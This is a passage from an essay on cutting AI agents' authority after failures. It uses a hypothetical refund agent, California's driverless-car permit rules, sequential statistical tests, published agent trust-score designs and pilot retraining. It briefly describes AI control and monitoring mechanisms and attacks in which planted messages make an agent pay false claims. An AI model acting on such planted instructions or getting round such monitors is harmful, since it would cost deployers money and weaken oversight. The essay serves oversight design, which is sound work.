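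A failure usually does less harm if it can be reversed. The retailer can still pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, and apologize, but money sent to a fraudster is usually gone. It may therefore be better to make an action reversible than to bar the agent from taking it. For example, the retailer could hold large refunds for 24 hours and check them before paying.

The chance of recurrence matters because a demotion can prevent only future failures. If the payment service is working properly again, blocking it protects nobody. The FAA's credit for corrective action therefore makes sense for agents, though its interest in blame does not. A repair that prevents the next failure is a good reason to cut authority less, whatever it reveals about anyone's attitude.

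### The break-even rule

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *v* be what the retailer saves when the agent handles a request without approval, *L* the average loss when it gets one wrong, and *f* the share that it will get wrong. The average gain per request is

*v* − *f* × *L*.

The permission is worth keeping as long as this is positive, which means as long as

*f* < *v* / *L*.

The saving counts on every request, including the ones the agent gets wrong, because staff don't have to handle those either. Suppose the figures for the refund agent are as follows:

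| Refund | Saving per request | Loss per failure | Break-even failure rate | Average gain at 0.5% | Average gain at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (up to $50) | $2 | $25 | 8% | $1.88 | $1.50 |
| Medium ($50 to $500) | $4 | $200 | 2% | $3.00 | $0 |
| Large ($500 to $5,000) | $10 | $2,000 | 0.5% | $0 | −$30.00 |

If a fault raises a level 4 agent's failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, the agent should lose its authority over large refunds, which now lose the retailer an average of $30 each. Medium refunds break even and small ones still save money. The retailer should therefore move the agent to level 3, or to level 2 if the retailer wants some margin for error, but not to level 1. Large refunds were only breaking even before the fault, so level 4 was already hard to justify.

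Now suppose the agent's 1,000 daily requests consist of 780 small, 200 medium and 20 large ones. It saves the retailer about $2,060 a day before the fault and $570 after it. Taking away its authority over large refunds raises the savings to $1,170. Switching the agent off reduces them to zero, which is worse than leaving the faulty agent's authority unchanged.

The rule assumes that the staff who take over make no mistakes. If they get a share *h* of requests wrong, with similar losses, the break-even rate rises to *h* + *v* / *L*. With a staff error rate of 1%, the break-even rate is 3% for medium refunds and 1.5% for large ones. An agent that fails 2% of the time should still lose authority over large refunds, but it should clearly keep authority over medium ones.

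*L* also has to include losses to other people. A wrongly refused refund leaves the retailer with more money, so a retailer that counted only its own losses might see these failures as a benefit. Recoverable losses reduce *L*. If the retailer can get back half of what the agent overpays, *L* falls by half and the break-even rate doubles.

The failure rate, *f*, is the hardest number to know, since a few failures may not show whether it has risen. For rare disasters, a deployer may never know it well enough. If an action saves $10 and a failure would cost $10 million, the break-even rate is one in a million. The agent would need about three million actions without a failure before the deployer could be 95% confident that its rate was that low. An action like this should need a person's approval from the start, however good the agent's record is.

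### Cutting by task instead of by rank

The retailer's levels rank permissions by refund amount, but a fault may be unrelated to the amount. Suppose the agent misreads only the policy on damaged goods, which account for a tenth of requests of every size. If it gets 2% of all requests wrong but still only 0.5% of the others, it must be getting 15.5% of the damaged-goods requests wrong, which is too many even for small refunds. The retailer should stop the agent from paying damaged-goods refunds on its own and leave the rest of its authority unchanged. This would save about $1,860 a day, compared with $1,170 if the retailer took away its authority to pay large refunds.

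Sanctions on people mostly lower their overall level of authority, rather than removing it only for the task they failed at. A banned driver usually can't drive any car on any road, although German courts can limit a short ban to one type of vehicle. This may be partly because someone who is careless at one task tends to be careless at others, whereas a software fault can come from a single document.

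Larsen and Moghaddam propose to attach trust to an agent's skills instead of to the agent itself. Each skill has one of four levels:

- **Shadow:** the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- **Assist:** a person approves each draft.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample.
- **Full:** the agent acts freely, and people review the record afterwards.

The same sales agent could assess potential customers at the full level while its contract negotiation stays in shadow. The retailer could move the refund agent down to "assist" for damaged-goods claims and leave it at "autonomous-sampled" for late deliveries.

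A program with fixed rules may lower a skill's level after a severe decline in performance, but only a person may raise it. The agent cannot edit its own level, and code outside the model checks it before each action, as in the AWS design. Requiring a person only for promotions seems sensible, because a mistaken cut loses some useful work, while a mistaken promotion could do much more harm. But agents will be left with too little authority if nobody restores it.

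The check covers only whether the agent may use a skill, so an agent with permission to pay refunds could still pay the wrong amount. Larsen and Moghaddam partly address this by requiring approval for refunds above a threshold, however much trust the agent has elsewhere. They have not tested the design or specified how ordinary successes and failures should change a skill's level.

Demoting an agent one skill at a time works well only if faults stay within a single skill. If an outdated document caused the errors, the retailer should restrict every skill that depends on that document, even if it has noticed errors in only one.

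### California's permits for driverless cars

California's rules for driverless cars show how a regulator can restrict software in steps. Under the state's 2018 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit. According to the California State Assembly, it used this power against only Pony.ai and Cruise.

In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise to expand its commercial service to 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV considered a suspension too drastic and instead arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. This probably reduced the number of incidents, but it did not make the remaining cars safer per mile.

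On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). (The Assembly paper calls this a revocation.) The suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver (GM Authority, 2023).

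According to the Times of San Diego, the California DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In the suspension order, the DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose at a meeting on 3 October that the car had made a pullover manoeuvre after the collision, and that this omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety.

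That second reason would justify a broad restriction even if nobody cared about blame. A regulator can choose a narrow cut only if it knows what went wrong, which it can't if the company withholds part of the evidence. The retailer therefore has another reason to keep the agent's log itself instead of leaving it to the vendor.

The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the agency impose "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not require a full suspension or revocation. These measures include limits on fleet size, area, road type, weather and hours, and a requirement to have a test driver or support staff in the car. The list is open-ended and does not mention speed, but the press release for the new rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,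 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), includes speed limits.

Each of these has a rough equivalent for the refund agent:

| Restriction on driverless cars | Equivalent for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller fleet | Fewer requests a day |
| Smaller area, fewer road types or no driving in certain weather | Fewer types of request |
| Shorter hours | Work only while staff are on duty |
| Lower speed | Lower payment limit |
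| Test driver or support staff in the car | Staff approve each refund |

The rules set no fixed scale of penalties. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, but no set number of notices leads to a restriction. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, but it can act immediately in some cases, such as when the cars pose an imminent hazard or the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. If it suspends a permit immediately because of an open federal recall, the suspension covers only the recalled vehicles. Restrictions also have no fixed length. The manufacturer submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

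The DMV used these powers against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May after several cars drove into construction zones, and began restoring them in late July. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem.

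This restriction cuts authority by task, barring Waymo from the type of road where the failures happened without affecting its rides on city streets. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to choose between stopping the whole service and relying on Waymo to limit it voluntarily, as it had with Cruise.

A ban on entering freeway construction zones would have been narrower still but useless, because the cars had already failed to stay out of them. A restriction should not depend on the ability that failed. The retailer would make this mistake if it told a refund agent that misjudges claims to handle only the clear ones, since the agent would decide which claims are clear.

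California's order applies only within the state, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, the pause covered five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If cars in those cities run the same software, they are likely to have the same fault.

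## Escalation: how many failures justify each step down

The break-even rule gives the right cut in authority for a known failure rate, but a deployer can only estimate that rate from individual failures, and even an acceptable agent has some. For the retailer's refund agent, one failure is weak evidence that its failure rate is too high, while four close together justify a demotion. This calculation doesn't depend on most of the usual reasons for punishing repeat offenders more severely.

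### Why repetition should matter at all

American law often penalises repeat offences heavily. *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Dana, 2001) cites federal statutes that double the penalty for repeat offences under the Clean Water Act and multiply it by up to ten for repeat workplace safety violations.

Economists find this puzzling. In their standard model, the right penalty is *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm from an offence and *p* is the chance of detection. If an offence does $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of detection, the penalty should be $1,000. Illegally dumping waste does the same harm whether it is a company's first offence or its tenth, so the formula gives no reason to raise the penalty. Dana argues that the penalty should sometimes fall, because authorities are more likely to catch people who already have a record. If the chance of detection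 doubles to 20%, the right penalty drops to $500.

One argument for escalation is that some people gain more from an offence than others, so a penalty that deters most people will not deter everyone, and persistent offenders need a harsher one. Economic models support this only under some conditions. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld) distinguishes four cases. Harsher penalties for repeat offenders may be best in one, milder penalties may be best in another, and the penalty should stay the same in the other two. *Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2009) finds that escalation can be best when offenders learn to evade detection. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) shows that a record can add to deterrence, because a first offender knows that a conviction will make the penalty for any later one harsher.

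Harré gives an example of escalating penalties in a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting saves a player one year in jail whatever the other does, but the rule adds λ years for each of the player's earlier defections. If λ is 0.4, the first three defections still shorten the player's sentence, but the fourth adds 1.2 years, more than the year it saves. Harré expects forward-looking AI systems to avoid building up such penalties, though he did not test this. The rule would not deter an agent that doesn't mind the penalty.

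A mild first penalty can also teach the offender, as Ostrom thought, but an agent that never reads the warning learns nothing from it. The enforcer can also learn. Miceli's (2012) survey, *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, cites work by Garoupa and Jellal in which low initial penalties may be best because the authorities learn about offenders from early offences. That benefit does apply to agents, because if the retailer leaves its agent running at a lower level after a failure, staff can find out what else it gets wrong.

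A third reason to start gently is that the first offence may have been an accident. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) models people who try to obey the law but sometimes break it by accident. In this model, penalties should rise with repetition if the gain from the offence is large, and fall if it is small. Rising penalties make obeying the law more attractive, presumably because law-abiding people seldom have two accidents and so seldom face the higher penalty.

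The accusation may also be wrong. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, contrasts graduated sanctions with "grim trigger", a strategy that ends cooperation permanently after a single breach. When monitoring is imperfect, one false report is enough to trigger this. Suppose the retailer's checking system wrongly flags one correct refund in every 1,000, and one flag means permanent removal. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and never makes a mistake would still have a 63% chance of being removed on its first day.

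"Graduated" means different things in the other models often cited in support of graduated punishment. In Iwasa and Lee's 2013 paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, fines grow with the size of the offence. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) reports that such fines may maximise the total payoff of everyone involved, although Iwasa and Lee's model is static and ignores the cost of punishing. As Iwasa and Lee's title indicates, the result depends on people being different, plausibly because a fine that deters the most determined offender is excessive for someone who misread a boundary.

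Differences in failure rate matter for agents too, but for another reason. If every refund agent failed at the same rate, a failure would not help show which one to restrict.

In the model by Couto and colleagues, the fine grows with the number of people in a group who fail to contribute. When the cost of running the punishing institution also varied with that number, groups facing a low risk of disaster reached their goal more than three times as often as under fixed fines and costs. In *Strict or graduated punishment?*, Nakamaru finds that strict punishment promotes cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours, while graduated punishment can do so when any player can interact with any other. None of these three models tests penalties that rise with an individual's record, so they are weak support for that kind of escalation.

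The last reason is that an offence is evidence about the offender. In Miceli's own model, some people gain a little from offending, some gain a lot, and some will offend whatever the penalty. The authorities cannot tell them apart at first, and punishing people is expensive. One possible policy is to let the first offence go and punish only the second. Under certain conditions, the main alternative is to put the whole penalty on the first offence, and letting it go is cheaper when

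(1 − *u*) × *h* < *u* × *C*.

Here *u* is the share of people whom no penalty deters, *h* is the harm from an offence, and *C* is the cost of imposing a penalty large enough to deter everyone else. If *h* is $100 and *C* is $300, leaving the first offence unpunished is cheaper once *u* exceeds 25%.

If nobody can be deterred, which may be true of refund agents, penalties in this model achieve nothing, so the best penalty is zero. This is because the model leaves out restriction, which prevents harm directly. When a penalty can also restrict the offender, it matters how likely the offender is to fail again, and a second failure makes that more likely even if the agent has no motives.

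Two of the four reasons pass the transfer test. Tolerance of accidents and wrong accusations favours waiting, while evidence about what kind of agent this is favours acting. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they choose how much evidence to require.

### Three failures in 100 actions

Suppose the retailer considers a failure rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% unacceptable. In the last section's figures, an agent with the lower rate (the sound agent) broke even on large refunds, and one with the higher rate (the bad agent) lost $30 on each. A demotion is false if the agent's true failure rate is acceptable.

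The simplest rule divides the agent's work into windows of 100 actions and demotes it if any window contains too many failures. Each window then serves as a look-back period, meaning the time or number of actions during which a past failure still counts. If failures are independent of one another, the chances of demotion in one window are:

| Failures needed for demotion | Sound agent | Bad agent |
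| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 87% |
| 2 | 9% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

A three-failure rule demotes a sound agent in only 1.4% of windows, but it misses the bad agent in about two windows out of three. Over ten windows it catches the bad agent 98% of the time, and the chance of demoting a sound agent rises to about 13%. The refund agent gets through ten windows in a day, so a sound agent would lose authority about once a week.

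A longer window separates bad agents from sound ones much better. If the retailer demotes an agent for 11 failures in 1,000 actions, it demotes the bad agent 99% of the time and the sound one only 1.3% of the time. But the retailer may have to wait most of a day to act on a fault that was obvious by mid-morning. Short windows discard evidence at the boundary, so an agent could fail twice at the end of one window and twice at the start of the next without triggering the rule.

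All these figures assume that failures are independent, but software failures often aren't. If one confusing policy document causes failures in bursts of three, the sound agent still fails 0.5% of the time on average, but its chance of demotion in a window of 100 rises from 1.4% to about 15%. Before counting three failures separately, the retailer should check whether they have the same cause.

### A running total

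Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed a better method in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. Instead of waiting for a window to end, it updates a running total after every action and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The total starts at zero, and each result changes it by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is from a bad agent than from a sound one:

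- A failure is four times as likely from the bad agent, so it adds ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.386.
- A success is slightly less likely from the bad agent, so it changes the total by ln(0.98/0.995) = −0.0152.

The retailer then chooses the error rates it will accept, such as a 1% chance of demoting a sound agent and a 10% chance of clearing a bad one. At those rates, it demotes the agent when the total reaches ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 and clears it when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29.

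Three failures in a row raise the total only to 4.16, so an agent is demoted only after at least four. Four are enough if no more than 68 successes come in between. It takes about 91 successes to cancel one failure, and an agent that starts with 151 successes and no failures is cleared. On average, the test takes about 300 actions to reach a decision about the bad agent and about 270 for the sound one, both less than a third of a day's requests.

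After clearing the agent, the retailer should reset the total to zero. If the total were allowed to keep falling, a sound agent's total would reach about −82 after 10,000 actions. If an update then made the agent bad, the test would need roughly 6,400 extra actions, including about 130 failures, to detect it. The retailer could also start a newly updated agent at 1.386, as if it had already failed once, which would work like the lower points limit for new drivers.

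The 1% chance of a false demotion applies to each test, and a sound agent goes through three or four tests a day. It will therefore be falsely demoted about once every 27 days, compared with once a week under the rule of three failures in 100. If the retailer wants no more than one false demotion a year, it has to raise the threshold to about 7.1. Demotion then takes at least six failures, and reaching a decision about the bad agent takes about 480 actions on average, up from about 300.

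The same calculation can account for false flags. If the checking system wrongly flags 1% of correct refunds, a flag is only about twice as likely to come from the bad agent as from the sound one, so it adds 0.69 instead of 1.386. The retailer then needs about twice as many flags to reach the same confidence. It may be cheaper to have a person check each flag before counting it.

The retailer should also choose its error rates separately for each permission. On the last section's figures, the sound agent only breaks even on large refunds, so wrongly taking them away costs nothing, but leaving them with the bad agent costs $600 a day. For medium refunds, a false demotion loses $600 a day in savings, while a missed demotion costs nothing because the bad agent still breaks even on them.

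The agent should therefore lose its authority over large refunds on much weaker evidence. If the retailer accepts a 10% chance of a false demotion at this step, the threshold drops to 2.20, and two failures in quick succession are enough. For medium refunds, the retailer should look for evidence that the failure rate is well above 2%. A test of 2% against 5%, with the original error rates, needs at least five failures. The next step down therefore takes more failures than the first, without any assumption about how the agent feels about losing its authority.

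### Why traffic thresholds are the wrong model

A British driver with four three-point offences in three years faces a ban. The retailer's sound agent averages five mistakes per 1,000 requests, so under the same rule it would probably lose its authority on the first day.

Four is a reasonable number for drivers partly because the police miss most offences. If they catch one offence in 100, four entries on a driver's record probably represent about 400 offences. A complete log of an agent's work includes every failure, so four entries represent only four failures. The driver's record also leaves out journeys without an offence, so the authority cannot calculate a failure rate. The retailer can, and it should set its thresholds as rates over a number of actions instead of totals over a number of years.

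The severity of traffic penalties also partly reflects poor detection. Under the economists' formula, a 1% chance of detection makes the right penalty 100 times the harm, while near-certain detection makes it about equal to the harm. The multiplier is meant to deter, so the retailer has no reason to apply it to an agent even when detection is poor.

All this assumes that staff check every refund in the log. If they check a random tenth, Wald's test still works as long as the retailer counts only the checked refunds, but deciding about the bad agent then takes about three days instead of a third of a day. Relying on complaints is much worse, because customers who got too much money rarely complain. An agent's record would then look like a driver's, with most of the failures missing and no way to tell how many.

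### What current designs count as enough

Designers of demotion rules for AI agents disagree about how much a single failure should count. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) is the strictest of the four designs here. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has no formal standing as a standard. Under the draft, when an agent fails a check, the system must immediately require one more level of assurance for that class of action, such as a person's confirmation before the agent proceeds. The system can lower the requirement only after the agent's pass rate has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles.

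If the retailer checked every refund, this rule would take a sound agent from level 4 to level 1 after three failures, or about 600 requests on average. A single failure is a sensible trigger only for a check that a sound agent should almost never fail. The draft also seems inconsistent, because it makes one failure sufficient for a step down but describes a range of pass rates in which nothing changes. One failure among 100 passes could easily fall within that range. Zagarella lets the deployer choose the look-back period and the minimum sample size, the numbers that matter most for false demotions.

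*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score, which is computed from its record and used to set its authority. The score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row from the starting score therefore lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent can no longer change anything, and after the third it loses all its authority.

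This rule responds to how close together the failures are. If the bad agent failed once every 50 actions, its score would settle between about 0.48 and 0.68 and never reach 0.3, where it loses everything. The sound agent, failing once every 200 actions, would move between about 0.67 and 0.96. The scores therefore separate the two, but real failures are less evenly spaced, and a cluster could still remove either agent.

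The definition of an anomaly is more worrying because it includes any request that the authorisation system refuses, even if the agent made an honest mistake such as skipping a required step. Three such refusals close together would shut the agent out. In tests without any attack, adding AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 12 percentage points, so it evidently interferes with legitimate work.

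Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap as a whole on two collections of simulated attacks. In one, attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time without AgentCap and never with it. This is good evidence for checking each action outside the model, but it doesn't show what the trust score contributed. They tested the score separately in 23 configurations. Full removal took between one and ten anomalies, and every configuration approved the one legitimate request in its trial. These tests show how the settings affect the speed of removal, but not how often the rule would demote a sound agent over thousands of actions.

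AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* instead describes a score from 0 to 100 that averages an agent's results over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, and every new agent starts in the lowest, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion into it | What the agent may do |
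| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

An average like this can hide the failures that matter to the retailer. If accuracy is the percentage of actions the agent gets right, a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 2% lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and the total score by less than 0.4. The agent would keep its tier while losing $30 on every large refund. The window is also so short, at 50 actions, that the bad agent gets through it without a failure 36% of the time.

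AWS deals with part of this problem by treating safety separately. The system demotes an agent immediately, whatever its average, if its safety score falls below its own minimum or if the system detects an attempt to plant instructions in what the agent reads. Staff can also lower the safety score by rejecting the agent's proposals. If they reject 30%, the score cannot be higher than 70. The retailer could use a similar minimum for accuracy on large refunds. AWS presents the design as a starting template and gives no test results for it.

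The fourth design, from *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026), reacts to sudden change. It combines measures of trust, stability and risk into a readiness score, which corresponds to one of six levels of authority. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent immediately falls to the level that matches its new score. To rise one level, it must score at least 0.05 above the boundary three times in a row.

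They compared this with a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to move an agent in either direction. They used 100 simulated records in which an agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals, and counted the intervals in which the agent held more authority than its score justified.

| How quickly the score fell | Sudden-drop rule | Symmetric rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 0.8 of 20 | 9.8 of 20 |
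| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 of 20 | 10.1 of 20 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 of 20 | 10.3 of 20 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 of 20 | 9.9 of 20 |

The sudden-drop rule works very well when the score collapses, but it is nearly useless in a slow decline because no single drop is large enough to trigger it. The agent then keeps its authority however low the score gets. A bad update to a refund agent's instructions would raise its failure rate overnight, while a returns policy that goes out of date one product at a time would raise it slowly. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score, but have not tested it. Wald's running total would catch both kinds of decline, because it adds up small amounts of evidence.

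The levels in this test had no permissions attached, and the records came from a random number generator instead of a real agent. The results still show what the rule does with a given input, and its failure on gradual decline follows from how it works. But they can't show how often real agents decline gradually.

### Gaps between promotion and demotion

If an agent loses a tier when its score falls below 91 and regains it at 91, a score that wanders between 89 and 93 will keep moving it up and down. Each move changes the workload of the staff who handle its refunds, even though nothing about the agent has changed. In the AWS design, the agent drops when its score falls below 91 and does not return until it reaches 96, so scores between 89 and 93 cause only one demotion. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

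The gap has to be wider than the random variation in the score. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will average ten failures in 1,000 actions, but the count will typically vary by about three in either direction. If the retailer demoted it above 1.1% and restored it below 0.9%, it would regularly cross both lines by chance. Thresholds of 2% and 0.5% would rarely cause this problem, although an agent could spend a long time between them.

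An agent's level in that middle range depends on its history. Shihab and colleagues report that under their rule, two agents with identical current readings could end up at levels 0 and 3. This would raise a question of fairness if they were people, but the main problem with agents is that one of the two has the wrong amount of authority, and a person looking only at its level would misjudge its present condition.

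A gap does not stop oscillation if the demotion itself improves the score. At level 2, the refund agent pays only small refunds by itself, and these may be easier to get right. Its score could then rise until the retailer restored it to level 3, where it would start failing on medium refunds again. To avoid this, the retailer should let the demoted agent draft decisions on medium refunds and score those drafts against what staff decide. Promotion would then depend on how well the agent handles the work it would regain authority over.

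### When to skip steps

Some failures justify a large demotion immediately because a sound agent would almost never produce them. Suppose the refund agent tries to send money to an account that no customer has given it. If a sound agent does this once in 100,000 actions and an agent under an attacker's control does it once in 100, a single attempt adds ln(1,000) = 6.9 to Wald's total. That is well past the threshold of 4.50, so one such attempt is enough to justify action under the same test that allows three ordinary mistakes.

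AWS uses a similarly strict standard before release. A new version of an agent fails if it makes a single unauthorised tool call in any test that simulates an attack. This is easier to justify than a one-strike rule for agents already in operation, because the previous version keeps running when a release is blocked, so less useful work is lost.

The retailer should also skip a step that would not contain the harm. If a fraudster has found a message that makes the agent pay false claims, moving it from level 3 to level 2 lowers the limit on each claim to $50, but the fraudster can send more claims. The agent should go straight to level 1, where staff approve every payment. Zagarella's rule would move it there only after a second failure, while the design by Shihab and colleagues would allow an immediate drop of several levels if the score fell far enough.

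Employers skip the early warnings for theft or violence partly because the worker is so much to blame. A deployer can also skip them when nobody is to blame. If an update mistakenly doubles every refund, the first few payments are enough to show that the next 1,000 will be wrong too.

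## Remedial training for people and repair for agents

A demotion limits the damage a fault can do but leaves the fault in place. To remove it, the FAA retrains pilots, licensing authorities send drivers on courses, and a deployer can repair its agent. Driver courses do little or nothing to prevent crashes, and the FAA's figures don't show how well its training works. A deployer can test a repair much more thoroughly than anyone can test a retrained person, although a repair that passes its tests can still fail.

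### How the FAA retrains a pilot

Suppose the pilot who misread her chart and flew into controlled airspace is willing and able to correct the problem, and the inspector decides on remedial training. According to a lesson for flight instructors from the FAA (2024), the inspector then consults the managers of the local office and a programme manager in the FAA Safety Team, the part of the agency that promotes safe flying. The inspector and the programme manager agree on what the training should achieve. The programme manager then writes a syllabus, finds someone to teach it and asks the pilot for her views before she signs an agreement.

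The teacher can be a flight instructor, an examiner or a flying school, and online courses can cover part of the syllabus. The FAA's sample agreement, for the pilot of a single-engine Cirrus SR22, requires at least four hours of flight instruction and at least four hours of ground instruction on decision-making, fuel planning, the plane's navigation unit and engine failure. After Senator Jim Inhofe landed on a closed runway in Texas in 2010, he took four hours of ground instruction and three of flight instruction in place of legal enforcement, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *FAA satisfied with senator's remedial pilot training*.

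The FAA has standard courses for some common mistakes. Flying magazine reported in 2015 that pilots could take one after a first runway incursion, which usually means entering a runway without permission. Pilots who did it again might get the same course or face legal action.

The pilot pays for the remedial training, reports on her progress and has to finish by a date set in the agreement. In 1999, AOPA described 90 days as typical. To prove she finished, she needs a written certificate that covers each part of the syllabus and states how proficient she became. The instructor tests her orally and in practice, using the standard for a private pilot's certificate where it applies.

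If she misses the deadline, the FAA can remove her from the programme, resume enforcement and re-examine her. By signing, she also waives the right to have a later enforcement case dismissed as too late, so the inspector can try training first without losing the chance to seek a penalty because of the six-month limit.

The agreement does not stop her from flying while she trains. But if she keeps making the same kind of flight and makes a similar mistake, the FAA may treat this as unwillingness to comply and withdraw the offer. A deployer can keep an agent demoted until the repair has passed its tests.

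*A Just Culture for Safety* (2024), an issue of the magazine FAA Safety Briefing, says remedial training is for pilots who broke a rule inadvertently and need better knowledge or skills. Speeding drivers usually know how to drive at the limit, so courses for them mostly try to change their attitude. Britain's speed awareness course, which police can offer instead of points for a minor offence, focuses on why people speed and what can happen when they do. Germany's seminar for drivers with points includes sessions with a psychologist.

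Sometimes a violation comes from a person's way of working rather than from their skill or attitude. One example in the FAA's lesson is a pilot who carries passengers without enough recent landings because he made a mistake using the computer program that tracks them. He needs to fix how he keeps track, and eight hours of navigation instruction wouldn't help with that.

### What courses achieve

*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 randomised trials of education for licensed drivers, with more than 300,000 drivers in total. Twenty trials tested remedial education for drivers with poor records, and four tested advanced courses for drivers in general.

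| Outcome | Trials | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic offences | 19 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Crashes | 15 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.41 |

A relative risk of 0.98 means that if 100 in every 1,000 untrained drivers crashed, 98 in every 1,000 trained drivers would. The confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a slight increase. Ker and colleagues concluded that the trials rule out even modest benefits.

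The reviewers rated the quality of the trials as poor and found signs of publication bias, so the 4% drop in offences may not be real. The trials are also old, published between 1962 and 2002, and all but one took place in the United States. Some of the education was only a letter or a manual, but that doesn't seem to explain the weak results, because group classes and individual sessions did not work substantially better.

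The remedial courses mostly tried to improve skills and knowledge. That may be one reason they achieved so little, if the drivers could already drive well enough and chose not to. California's first warning letter, which came with the prospect of losing the licence, cut crashes by 4.4% over six months, slightly more than the top of the range for the courses.

Ker and colleagues excluded driving skill as an outcome because they were not certain that better skills lead to fewer crashes. The same uncertainty weakens the FAA's proof of completion, which tests knowledge and skill. It shows that the pilot can read the chart with an instructor beside her, but not that she will read it carefully when alone and running late.

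Courses that target attitudes have had better results, at least in reducing offences. In a 2018 evaluation for the Department for Transport, the research company Ipsos MORI estimated that drivers who took the British speed awareness course were 12 to 23% less likely to be caught speeding again within six months. The evaluation found no statistically significant effect on injury crashes, which are rare enough that a small effect would be hard to detect.

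The German seminar is harder to judge from participants' records because drivers volunteer for it, and attending can remove a point. Someone who gives up her time to protect her licence would probably drive more carefully afterwards even without the seminar. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare participants with equally motivated drivers who could not attend, such as people on a waiting list.

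The FAA's results look much better than those of driver courses, but they have no comparison group. FAA Safety Briefing reports that the branch that oversees pilots had taken more than 44,000 compliance actions since 2015, and that each took about 30 days on average. It also reports that less than 1% of the certificate holders who had broken a rule in the previous two years had repeated the same type of breach. These figures cover every kind of compliance action, including a brief word of advice, so they are weak evidence about remedial training in particular. Inspectors also see only a tiny share of flights, so the FAA will often not find out if a pilot still misreads charts.

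Repeats were just as rare among pilots whom the FAA had punished. AOPA's *FAA's Compliance Program* (2019) puts the rate for fiscal year 2018 at under 1% after either compliance or enforcement action. Training may therefore be no worse than a penalty at preventing repeats, but pilots are seldom caught in the first place, so few would be caught again whatever the FAA did.

The FAA now assesses the programme. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) criticised the lack of any evaluation. According to GAO's follow-up notes, the FAA produced evidence in May 2025 of four years of annual assessments, and GAO then closed its recommendation. One goal in those assessments is that people correct the breaches the FAA finds, which is easier to measure than whether flying has become safer.

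### Where to repair an agent

Telling the refund agent about its mistake is the closest equivalent to counselling a pilot, but it usually achieves less. Suppose the agent refuses a refund for a phone with a cracked screen, and a member of staff tells it that cracked screens count as damage. The model can use this correction only while it remains in the context. The next customer's request starts a new conversation without it, so the agent may repeat the mistake. Even within one long conversation, the software can drop the correction when it shortens the history to make room.

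A lasting repair has to change something that later requests will also use.

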